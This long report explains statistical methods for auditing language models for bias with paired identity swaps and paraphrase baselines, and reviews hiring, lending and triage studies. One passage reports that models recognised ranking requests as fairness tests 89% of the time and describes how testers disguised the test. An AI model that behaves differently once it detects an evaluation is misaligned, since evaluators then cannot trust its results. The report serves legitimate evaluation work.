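Testing the effect of style requires changing most of the words while keeping the facts. The method comes from a 1960 study by the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues. Bilingual speakers in Montreal recorded the same passage in English and in French, and listeners rated the personality behind each voice without knowing that they heard each speaker twice. Both English- and French-speaking listeners rated the English recordings more favourably on many traits. The method became known as the *matched-guise technique* because each speaker appears in two guises.

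In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched guise technique to language models. They gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and asked for judgements about the writer. The models judged writers of African American English more harshly, for example by matching them with less prestigious jobs. This prejudice did not appear when the researchers named the writer's race, so a test that relied on racial labels would have missed it.

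In Priest's study, two models each wrote all 36 guises of every complaint. In one decision system, differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47% of the variation in scores among versions of the same complaint, while effects of the writer's profile that appeared in both sets accounted for 1.6%. A tester who used only one rewriting model could easily mistake that model's way of writing for an effect of the style.

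A guise may also be a stereotype, because a model wrote it to sound like, for example, a poor rural writer. People who write in that style should read a sample before the test.

### Checking the facts

The easiest check is a program that compares every amount and date in the two versions. Priest's program found different dollar amounts in 0.3% of the rewrites and different years in 1.0%. Pairs that restate a gain as a loss need a different rule, because their percentages should add up to 100% instead of matching, as "92%" and "8%" do.

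A program like this misses changes in who did what or how certain the writer was. Priest therefore gave samples, without the outcomes, to two language models that had no part in the decisions. The models listed every factual difference and judged whether it could reasonably change the remedy. They flagged 99% and 98% of the deliberate factual changes. On ordinary rewrites, however, one flagged important changes in 3.3% of cases and the other in 11.7%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.16, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

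Auditors like these catch obvious changes but are unreliable on subtle ones. A human reviewer should read every pair that either auditor flags and a random sample of the rest. This reviewer should not know the model's decisions, since they may be tempted to find a factual error in a pair that produced an awkward result.

The check should also be independent of the system under test. Yashwant and colleagues propose measuring how far the ranking score moves to check that an added identity cue has not altered a candidate's qualifications. But they also count a change in that score as bias, so the check cannot show whether a large change means that the rewrite damaged the résumé or that the ranking system is biased.

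*Positive controls* guard against the opposite problem, a model that looks fair because it barely uses the file. The tester changes a relevant fact and checks that the decision changes. Priest had a model make two altered copies of each of 200 complaints, one that added a documented bank error and one that put the customer at fault. In every system, the difference between these two versions was at least 49 times the largest difference between groups of writing styles. Blaming the customer also made the writer seem less confident, so the controls did not completely isolate the change in facts.

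A strong control does not prove that a test can detect a small bias. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to their triage rankings to check whether their analysis would find them. The analysis reliably found the larger gaps, but not gaps as small as the ones they were looking for.

### A credit application in four versions

The following example uses the loan applicant from the start of the report. The tester wants to change only her name or her style.

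| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | My name is Emily Walsh. I would like to borrow $12,000 for a delivery van. I earn $3,900 a month and pay $640 a month on existing debts. I have missed one payment in three years. |
| New name | My name is Lakisha Washington. I would like to borrow $12,000 for a delivery van. I earn $3,900 a month and pay $640 a month on existing debts. I have missed one payment in three years. |
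| Blunt style | Emily Walsh here. I want $12,000 for a delivery van. I make $3,900 a month. I've got $640 in debts. Missed one payment in three years. |
| Formal style | I, Emily Walsh, wish to borrow $12,000 to purchase a delivery van. My income is $3,900 per month, of which $640 goes towards existing debts. In three years, I have missed one payment. |

A program that compares the numbers passes all four versions because each contains the same figures. But the blunt version changes a fact. The applicant originally spends $640 every month on her debts, about 16% of her income, but in the blunt version she owes $640 in total, less than a week's pay.

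A blind auditor comparing the two texts would list this difference and mark it as important. The tester can then change the sentence to "I pay $640 a month on debts" and run the checks again. Without the auditor, if a model approved only the blunt version, its decision would seem to depend on the blunt style when it was a reasonable response to a smaller debt.

### One at a time or side by side

A tester can ask the model to rate each version separately or to rank several together. Separate ratings keep the versions from influencing each other, but they can hide a preference if the model gives nearly everyone a 4 out of 5. Ranking can reveal small preferences but makes the test easy to recognise.

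When Vohra and Ravikiran presented one profile under four names, each associated with a different race, the five models always ranked the candidates as equal. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race. When asked in a separate session what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

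To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank candidates of different quality, rotating the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models then described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time. The rotation was necessary because being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race in the same rankings, although the difference was within the margin of error. Answer options need rotating too, because one of Priest's systems chose the same remedy under all six orders of the three options for only 85% of texts.

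Rotation may not balance the groups when a tester analyses only part of the data. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, which reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to lower scores by 0.32 points. Those names were on weaker applications in that subset, and the difference shrank to 0.01 points when Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications. Testers should check that every subset they report gives each group the same cases.

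An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them separately but penalised some of them when ranking them together. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. Their hiring data could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the earlier study, but their lending and triage data could not. A lender that scores each application separately should therefore run its main test that way, and a recruiter that ranks candidates should test the ranking.

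## Measuring inconsistency and separating it from noise

Once a model has decided on both versions of every case, each pair falls into one of four groups: both versions succeed, both fail, only the first succeeds, or only the second does. Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In 953 pairs, the model invited only the candidate with the White-sounding name to a phone screen. In 443 pairs, it invited only the candidate with the Black-sounding name. This gives:

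flip rate = (953 + 443) / 24,024 = 5.8%

directional gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Even a model with no preference would rarely split its flips exactly in half, so a tester has to work out how uneven a split could be by chance. The tester also has to measure how often the same model flips after an edit unrelated to race.

### Testing whether the flips lean one way

The standard tool for the uneven split is *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It uses only the flips, because a pair with matching decisions favours neither name. If GPT-3.5-turbo had no overall preference, each of its 1,396 flips would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. With b and c as the numbers of flips in each direction, the test statistic is:

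χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (953 − 443)² / 1,396 = 186

Without any preference, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for 186.

Gao and colleagues use a version that subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. This "continuity correction" lowers the result only to 185.6, but it matters in small tests. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often each version gives a false alarm with 10 to 100 pairs when the intended rate is 5%. The corrected version averaged 1.9%, so it is too conservative and misses real differences. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which uses exact coin-toss probabilities but counts the observed split at half weight. Its false alarm rate did not exceed 5% in any of their 9,595 scenarios.

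One of their examples is a study of 161 cancer patients, in which 16 changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The *p-value* is the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither direction were favoured, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In this study the p-value is 0.055 with the correction and 0.035 with mid-p. A tester with only a few dozen flips should therefore choose the version of the test before seeing the results.

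McNemar's test is no help in detecting arbitrariness. The middle row of this table keeps GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396 flips but splits them evenly.

| Model | Only White name invited | Only Black name invited | Flip rate | Gap (points) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 | 186 |
| Invented even split | 698 | 698 | 5.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 | 0.5 |

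In the invented case, changing the name still changes 1,396 decisions, but the gap and the test statistic are both zero. The last row shows a real model that Gao and colleagues tested. It has twice as many flips as GPT-3.5-turbo but no detectable gap, so someone who looked only at the gap would consider it the better model.

The flip rate does not show which way decisions changed, and it depends on the cases as well as the model. If a tester adds 10,000 clearly unqualified applicants whom the model rejects under every framing, the flip rate falls although the model has not changed. Flip rates from two tests are therefore comparable only if similar shares of the cases are close to the cut-off.

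### How many pairs a test needs

A test that is too small will usually find nothing, whether or not the model is biased. The *power* of a test is its probability of detecting a gap of a given size that really exists, and 80% is a common target. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* gives a formula from Connor (1987). If f is the flip rate, g is the gap and the significance level is 5%, the number of pairs for 80% power is:

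n = [1.96 √f + 0.84 √(f − g²)]² / g²

Suppose a tester expects 6% of pairs to flip and wants to detect a gap of one percentage point, with 3.5% of pairs flipping one way and 2.5% the other. Then f is 0.06, g is 0.01 and n is about 4,700. Halving the gap to half a point quadruples n to about 18,800. Keeping the one-point gap but doubling the flip rate to 12% doubles n to about 9,400, because the same gap is harder to detect among more flips.

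Many published tests are much smaller than this. With 500 pairs and a 6% flip rate, the smallest gap a tester could reliably detect is about three points. With 100 pairs at the same flip rate, the tester could not reliably detect any gap, because even if every flip went against the same group, the test would need about 130 pairs. The flip rate is rarely known beforehand, so it makes sense to estimate it first with a few hundred pairs. Stata, a statistics program, can then calculate how many pairs the full test needs from the expected share of flips in each direction.

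The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, which is often false. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings, and something in a posting might make the model sensitive to names in all four. To account for this, they used a *cluster bootstrap*. They drew 6,006 whole postings at random, allowing repeats, recalculated the gap, and did this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for GPT-3.5-turbo ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. In their data, this method led to the same conclusions as McNemar's test.

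A tester can allow for clustering in advance by multiplying the required number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of pairs per cluster and r is the correlation between effects within a cluster. With four pairs per posting and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 4,700 pairs to about 7,500. The problem is worse with templates. If a tester makes 100 pairs from each of 12 base profiles and the correlation is only 0.1, the 1,200 pairs provide about as much information as 110 independent ones, so writing more profiles helps far more than adding names to the same few.

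Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If a tester checks 14 unbiased models at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks biased is about 51%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a gap in any one model counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0036. Two of the smaller race gaps that Gao and colleagues found, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.019, are not significant by this standard. The stricter standard also requires more data, about 8,500 pairs instead of 4,700 in the example above. A tester who cares mainly about one comparison should name it before the test and treat the others as exploratory.

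### Measuring changes in probability

At temperature 0, counting decisions picks up a fall in the probability of "yes" from 55% to 48% but misses a fall from 95% to 60%. If the probabilities are available, a tester can measure the change with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD). Let P be the probabilities of each answer for the original version, Q the probabilities for the edited version, and M the average of the two. Then:

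JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of P × log₂(P / M) over all the answers. The JSD is 0 if the answers have the same probabilities in both versions, and 1 if the model is certain to answer "yes" to one version and "no" to the other. It is 0.0035 for the change from 55% to 48% and 0.14, about 40 times as large, for the change from 95% to 60%.

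Yang and colleagues measured how much this extra information helps by adding artificial effects of known size to two models' real answers to medical questions and checking which measures detected them. On one question about whether patients needed to see a doctor, the JSD detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate detected them barely more often than it gave false alarms.

The JSD doesn't show direction, since a rise from 60% to 95% gives the same value as a fall from 95% to 60%. It also can't be negative, so its average will be above zero after almost any edit, and it means little without a baseline. If a tester has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs, ten runs give estimates in steps of ten percentage points, and two identical versions will often seem to differ.

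*Signed regression* adds the direction. It usually works with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". The log-odds are 0 at 50%, and adding 1 raises 50% to 73%. In the simplest form that Yang and colleagues use, the model for each file is:

change in log-odds = β × d + error

Here d is +1 if the edit turns a man's file into a woman's and −1 if it turns a woman's file into a man's. The best estimate of β is the average of each change multiplied by its d.

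Suppose a tester edits the applicant's gender in four loan files. Two edits change a man to a woman, and the log-odds of approval change by −0.6 and −0.2. The other two change a woman to a man, and the log-odds change by +0.5 and −0.1. After multiplying by d, the four numbers are −0.6, −0.2, −0.5 and +0.1, so β is −0.3. On average, presenting the applicant as a woman lowers the log-odds by 0.3, which would reduce a 50% chance of approval to about 43%.

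Editing in both directions also cancels out any damage that all edits do equally. For example, if every edit makes a file slightly clumsier and lowers its log-odds by 0.2, the drop affects the woman's version in half the files and the man's version in the other half, so it cancels out in the average difference between them. A tester who only turned men's files into women's would mistake the drop for bias against women.

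Opposite biases in different types of job cancel out as well, so the tester should also estimate β separately for each type. β does not measure how many decisions changed, which depends on how many files were close to the cut-off.

### Comparing an identity swap with a paraphrase

None of these measures can separate the effect of a person's gender from the effect of the changed words, so the tester also needs the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues propose comparing the effects of the gender swap and the paraphrase on the same cases.

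One experiment tested a model with 8 billion parameters on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The patient's gender should not matter in any of the 919. Swapping the gender changed the model's answer to 14.9% of the questions, and paraphrasing one sentence changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% figure alone would exaggerate the evidence of gender bias.

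A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), so gender seemed to have an effect beyond that of rewording, on roughly one question in 70. The larger model was more stable than the smaller one but more clearly sensitive to gender. Comparing only the two models' raw flip rates after a gender swap would have suggested that the smaller model was more sensitive.

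The paraphrase used to measure noise has to change about as much text as the swap. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient texts by different amounts and asked a model whether each patient could manage at home. The model flipped 6% of its answers when the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it changed 60%. If a tester compares a gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens with a paraphrase that changes 20%, the swap will look harmless even if the model is biased. If the paraphrase changes very little text, any swap can look like bias.

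Yang and colleagues calculated the share of tokens that each swap changed, then had another language model write a paraphrase that changed the same share to within half a percentage point, allowing up to 50 attempts. In a message from a 28-year-old woman whose arms hurt when she sneezed, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". This worked for 98% of the gender edits, but when an edit rewrote more than a fifth of the text, only 22% of the paraphrases came close enough.

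A baseline edit can match the length of the edit being tested but change a less prominent word. A patient's sex is more prominent in a medical file than the word "somewhat", and changing a prominent word may affect a model's decision more, whatever the word means. A tester could add a second baseline that changes a similar kind of word, for example by replacing one woman's name with another.

### Why running the same prompt twice is not enough

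An easier method is to rerun the unchanged file and count how often the answer differs. This measures the randomness in picking an answer, but not how the model reacts to a harmless edit. At temperature 0, the two effects can differ greatly in size.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had models read short descriptions of emergency patients and assign one of five levels of urgency. When they ran about 500 descriptions twice through Google's Gemini-3-Flash at temperature 0, the level changed in 0.4% of cases. When they replaced each patient's first name with another associated with the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, the level changed in 18.5% of cases. A tester who compared a gender swap only with the 0.4% from identical reruns would therefore attribute to gender many changes that any new name can cause.

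Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation. The name swaps suggest that this fixed threshold is too low for some models. Measuring the baseline for each model and each kind of edit is better.

Yang and colleagues compared the two baselines directly. They drew ten answers for each original text and ten for each edited text, then shuffled the 20 answers between the two versions many times to see how large a difference would arise by chance. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than repeated sampling could explain. In 12 of those 14, they could not distinguish the effect from that of a paraphrase. The comparison is imperfect because the two analyses used different statistics, and Yang and colleagues do not estimate how much of the difference this explains.

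### Applying the baseline to published findings

The 24 combinations come from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether irrelevant details affect models more than clinicians. Its study of gender and style used 100 patient texts, some from cancer cases and some from an online health forum. A language model made four new versions of each text: one with the patient's gender swapped, one with it removed, one with hesitant wording ("maybe", "sort of") and one with colourful wording ("wow", "really"). Four models and a group of medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a resource such as a lab test. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than the students.

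They based this on *mutual information*, which is high when the decision on one version predicts the decision on the other well. It is a poor measure of consistency when nearly all the answers are the same. A model that says "yes" to 99% of cases and never flips scores only 0.08 bits, because its answers hardly vary. A person who says "yes" half the time and flips on 20% of cases scores 0.28 bits. The models hardly ever recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended a resource, so their low scores on those two questions do not show that they flipped more often than the students.

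Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with two of Meta's Llama models and added paraphrases of matching length. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. Only five were significant after a Bonferroni correction, all involving colourful writing on the smaller model. Colourful writing flipped that model's answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Some of this difference may be due to length, because many colourful versions were too long for the paraphrases to match. Neither gender edit had an effect distinguishable from that of paraphrasing.

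With 100 texts, a small effect of gender could easily go undetected, especially in the flip rate. The JSD showed no effect either, which makes the null result somewhat more convincing. Together, the two measures provide good evidence against a large effect of gender in these two models, but only weak evidence against a small one.

The second reanalysis concerns DiscrimEval, a well-known test introduced in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). Tamkin, Askell and colleagues had a language model write 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, offer a job or grant a visa, with "yes" always the good outcome. They filled in each decision with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which produced 9,450 prompts.

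Tamkin and colleagues recorded the probability of "yes" and converted it to log-odds. They used a regression to estimate the average effect of each characteristic compared with a white man aged 60, while allowing the effect to vary between decisions. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when names replaced the explicit labels. Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote the prompts in other styles, including emotional language, bullet points and careless typing, and found that the effects varied in size but mostly kept the same direction.

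Yang and colleagues ran the version with explicit labels on the two Llama models and found a similar pattern. On the larger model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. They made 14 comparisons (two for gender, four for race and eight for age), each with its own paraphrases. The effect of changing the demographic label was not significantly larger than the effect of paraphrasing in any of them. They point out that this does not contradict the original result, which came from a different model.

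The result is also limited because all the tests compared the size of the changes and ignored their direction. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half, while the label "Black" raises them by 1 in every scenario. The changes are equally large, so a test of size would detect no difference, even though only the label favours a group on average. Yang and colleagues explain that signed regression does not fit DiscrimEval well because every comparison uses the same reference person. They could still have compared the average signed change from each label with that from its paraphrases. Without that comparison, the 14 null results do not show that the Llama models treat the groups equally.

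### Checking that the method can find bias

As a positive control, to check that the method was not rejecting so many apparent effects because it was too strict, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the Llama models "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far more often than after a paraphrase. They also added one year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer. On the smaller model, one of the five measures gave a p-value just below the 0.05 threshold, and the other four showed no significant effect.

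Yang and colleagues used Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, for a harder test than whether a model notices an explicit change of gender. They asked two of Alibaba's Qwen models whether each biography described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the genders in both directions. In a signed regression on 4,472 biographies, changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, a result extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

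This bias barely affected the decisions. In the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. Most biographies were so clearly about a professor or a nurse that a shift of 0.5 did not change the answer. Such a shift could matter more in a system that ranks people by score. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate no longer detected the smaller model's bias, but signed regression still did.

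Yang and colleagues warn against overinterpreting a null result. Any change of meaning in the paraphrases inflates the baseline and makes a real effect of gender harder to detect, and their medical datasets were small. Gender may still have an effect when a test finds no difference between swapping gender and paraphrasing. Showing that an effect is too small to matter requires an equivalence test, with the largest negligible effect chosen in advance.

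### When a bias is no larger than the noise

Suppose a lender's model changes its decision on 100 of 1,000 loan files after a paraphrase, with 50 applicants gaining a loan and 50 losing one. Changing the names from White-sounding to Black-sounding also flips 100 decisions, but 70 applicants lose a loan and 30 gain one, a net loss of 40 loans for applicants with Black-sounding names. The flip rates are identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal this effect. McNemar's test, which compares losses with gains, does detect it. The statistic for the name change is (70 − 30)² / 100 = 16, well above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84.

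Young and Matthews found a similar pattern in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. Replacing a patient's name with another from the same gender and race changed the level of urgency in 9.9% of 9,346 pairs. Changing only the gender and keeping the name had a similar effect, changing the level in 11.0%. But the woman's version got the less urgent level in roughly 630 pairs and the man's in roughly 400, a ratio of 1.57. This gap of about 2.4 percentage points is far larger than chance would produce. Some of the changes may have come from a mismatch between name and gender, as in "Keisha, 59-year-old male", but the original patients included both men and women, so a reaction to mismatches should affect both sexes.

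A directional effect can be unfair even when it is no larger than the noise, because its harm accumulates against one group, whereas harm from random rewording is spread across everyone and largely cancels out between groups. After 100,000 applications, the lender in the example would have denied Black applicants about 4,000 more loans than if the same applicants had had White-sounding names. For a single applicant, a stray synonym can be about as risky as a name, which is a good reason to make the model more stable as well.

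The paraphrase baseline is still useful for a directional effect, because particular words can also push decisions one way. For example, a rare name might lower scores because it is rare. The tester can check whether paraphrases also shift decisions in one direction, and whether the original effect persists with other names and other identity cues. If paraphrases shift decisions equally often in both directions, and several cues for the same group all shift them the same way, a quirk of wording is no longer a good explanation.

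## What paired tests found in hiring and lending

When a model judges job applicants one at a time, changing the name usually shifts a group's success rate by a few percentage points at most. In recent tests, the shift has more often favoured women and Black applicants than men and White applicants, though some large tests found no gap at all. There are fewer tests of lending, and their results conflict on whether models treat Black applicants worse. In both fields, individual decisions can change often even when the groups' success rates are equal.

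### Fourteen models and the same job postings

Gao and colleagues used 6,007 real US postings for entry-level jobs, chosen to match the large firms in Kline and colleagues' experiment. They gave the same invented candidates to fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, had the 2.12-point gap in favour of White-sounding names calculated earlier, almost the same as the gap among Kline and colleagues' real employers. But those employers contacted 24% of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo invited 91%. Its gap is easier to see among the rejections, because it turned away roughly 8% of the candidates with White-sounding names and 10% of those with Black-sounding names.

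None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and seven of those gaps remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The results for sex are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the twelve other models with results for sex favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no gap.

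The table gives eight of the models. A positive gap favours White-sounding names or men, and a negative gap favours Black-sounding names or women.

| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Race flip rate | Sex gap (points) | Sex flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 | 4.3% |
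| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 | 7.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 | 5.7% |

The gaps in OpenAI's models shrank over the three years, and GPT-5.4-mini has no detectable gap on race or sex. However, it gave the two candidates different answers in 7.4% of the race pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Gao and colleagues did not rerun unchanged files or reword them, so their data cannot show how many of these differences any small edit would have caused.

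They also suggest that the same change in training pushed models towards both Black and female candidates, and cite a correlation between the race and sex gaps across models. In their own figures, that correlation is about 0.3 for the thirteen models, but about zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, has the largest gap in favour of women and no significant race gap.

The task was simpler than real screening. The models were given the firm, job title, location and date of each posting, but no description of the work, and had to answer in one word. Gao and colleagues also switched off the reasoning that the GPT-5 models normally do before answering. Many of the fourteen models are small, cheap versions, which may behave differently from larger ones. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 had no significant gap.

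For unexplained reasons, GPT-oss-120b invited 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the sex test, although Gao and colleagues used the same prompt for both.

### Real applications for teaching jobs

Gao and colleagues describe their results as a reversal between generations of models. But only one of their models dates from 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues got the opposite result from a version of GPT-3.5. Gaebler's team tested eight models from 2023 and early 2024 on the Texas teaching applications described earlier. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and they generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5's differences were about average for the eight.

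Claude 2.0, another 2023 model, also favoured women and people who were not White in Tamkin and colleagues' test, so some models already favoured these groups before 2024.

In the two hiring studies, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a short structured profile, while Gaebler and colleagues gave it a full résumé and interview transcript and asked it to summarise the candidate before scoring. To check whether their own choices explained the result, Gaebler and colleagues removed the summary, left out the transcript, reworded the prompt by translating it into another language and back, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 still rated women and minorities higher in every variant.

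These checks make it unlikely that the summary or the transcript caused the disagreement. Other possible causes include the type of job, the yes-or-no format and differences between versions of GPT-3.5.

Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* summarises a later version of the study with eleven models. It describes the differences as modest, often a few percentage points, and suggests that developers may have overcorrected when they trained the models to avoid bias. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) raised a similar concern after finding that models scoring résumés were biased against men.

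Gaebler and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5's scores for the real applicants, without changing anyone's identity. If an employer interviewed only those who scored 5, it would select women, Black applicants and Hispanic applicants more often. If it also interviewed those who scored 4, it would select White applicants more often than Black or Hispanic ones, and men and women about equally. These estimates were imprecise because there were only 801 applicants, and real differences in qualifications could explain the gaps in selection rates.

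### Choosing between two candidates

Models show stronger preferences when they have to pick one of two people. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models with a job description and two invented CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Each model had to say which candidate was better qualified, then saw the same CVs with the names swapped. Across 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women.

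This percentage also shows how often the names must have decided the outcome. A model that picks the same CV both times picks one man and one woman, which keeps the share of women at 50%. Let w be the share of pairs in which the woman wins both times, and m the share in which the man does. Then:

share of choices going to women = 50% + (w − m) / 2

If that share is 56.9%, w − m is 13.8%, so the winning CV changed with the names in at least about 14% of pairs. Random sampling could add pairs of both kinds, but it would not favour women.

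The order of the candidates had an even larger effect. Models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first candidate, and Gemini-2.0-flash-thinking favoured the second. Swapping the names put men and women first equally often, so the order did not create the preference for women. But a recruiter who always lists candidates by application date would give early applicants an advantage unrelated to their qualifications.

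Other irrelevant details had smaller effects. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", models picked Candidate A 52.3% of the time. When only one candidate had pronouns such as "she/her" or "he/him" after their name, they picked that candidate 53.0% of the time.

The preference for women almost disappeared when the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women's scores were 0.09 standard deviations higher overall, and no individual model had a significant gap. The CVs in each pair were closely matched, so many of the choices were probably close enough that a slight preference could decide them. Rozado's result is therefore more relevant to choosing between finalists than to filtering a thousand applicants of very different quality.

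Being listed first mattered much less in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, improving a candidate's rank by only about a tenth of a place. The effect may have been weaker because the models were newer, the candidates differed more clearly in quality, or the models could declare a tie.

### Opposite biases in different occupations

A Bocconi University study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026 tested how language models write and score résumés. *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the experiment. Six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, helped produce 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. The researchers changed only the applicant's sex in the instructions, then had models score the candidates and suggest salaries.

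Across all the occupations, men and women scored almost the same. But in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, women scored higher than men by a similar amount.

In the study's hiring simulation, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. The models also suggested salaries averaging 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000.

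In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, argues that these opposite effects explain why earlier studies contradicted each other, since the average depends on the mix of jobs. That is probably part of the explanation, but the models Rozado tested preferred women in all 70 professions, including male-dominated ones, though not significantly for carpenters.

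The two studies found the same pattern across occupations. In Rozado's data, the preference for women was stronger in professions with a larger share of women, with a correlation of 0.48. The studies found different overall levels of preference, perhaps because Rozado's models had to choose between two people while the models in the Bocconi study scored candidates.

The Bocconi researchers also separated the effect of the applicant's sex from the effect of how the models had written the résumé. In an ordinary paired test, models gave the same résumé different scores when the researchers changed only the stated sex. When writing résumés, models also more often described women as friendly and willing to help colleagues, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, a separate program could still identify the intended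 sex 81% of the time.

A test that only swaps the name on a finished résumé would miss this second difference. If an employer or applicant uses a model to write the résumé, the test should have the model write from the same facts under different names. Giving the models detailed information about education and experience reduced the differences in the writing, but the scoring bias remained.

The results also depended partly on how the researchers signalled sex. When they used names instead of an explicit label, five of the six models still suggested lower salaries for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 suggested higher ones.

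Averages can also hide differences between jobs in real hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found adverse impact in individual positions that disappeared when they combined applications across positions.

### Ranking résumés by similarity

Tests of embedding models, which are used to rank résumés by their similarity to a job description, provide strong evidence of bias against Black applicants. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three of these models with more than 500 job listings. According to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), the models preferred White-associated names 85% of the time and Black-associated names 9% of the time. They preferred men's names 52% of the time and women's names 11% of the time. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume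 screening* reports that Black men faced especially severe discrimination.

These percentages measure how consistently the models preferred one group, not how far a name moved a résumé down the list. The 85% figure is therefore not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' gap of 2.12 points.

Similarity rankings can also change when the candidates' identities stay the same. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, had three language models rewrite real résumés to suit real job postings from before ChatGPT. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20.

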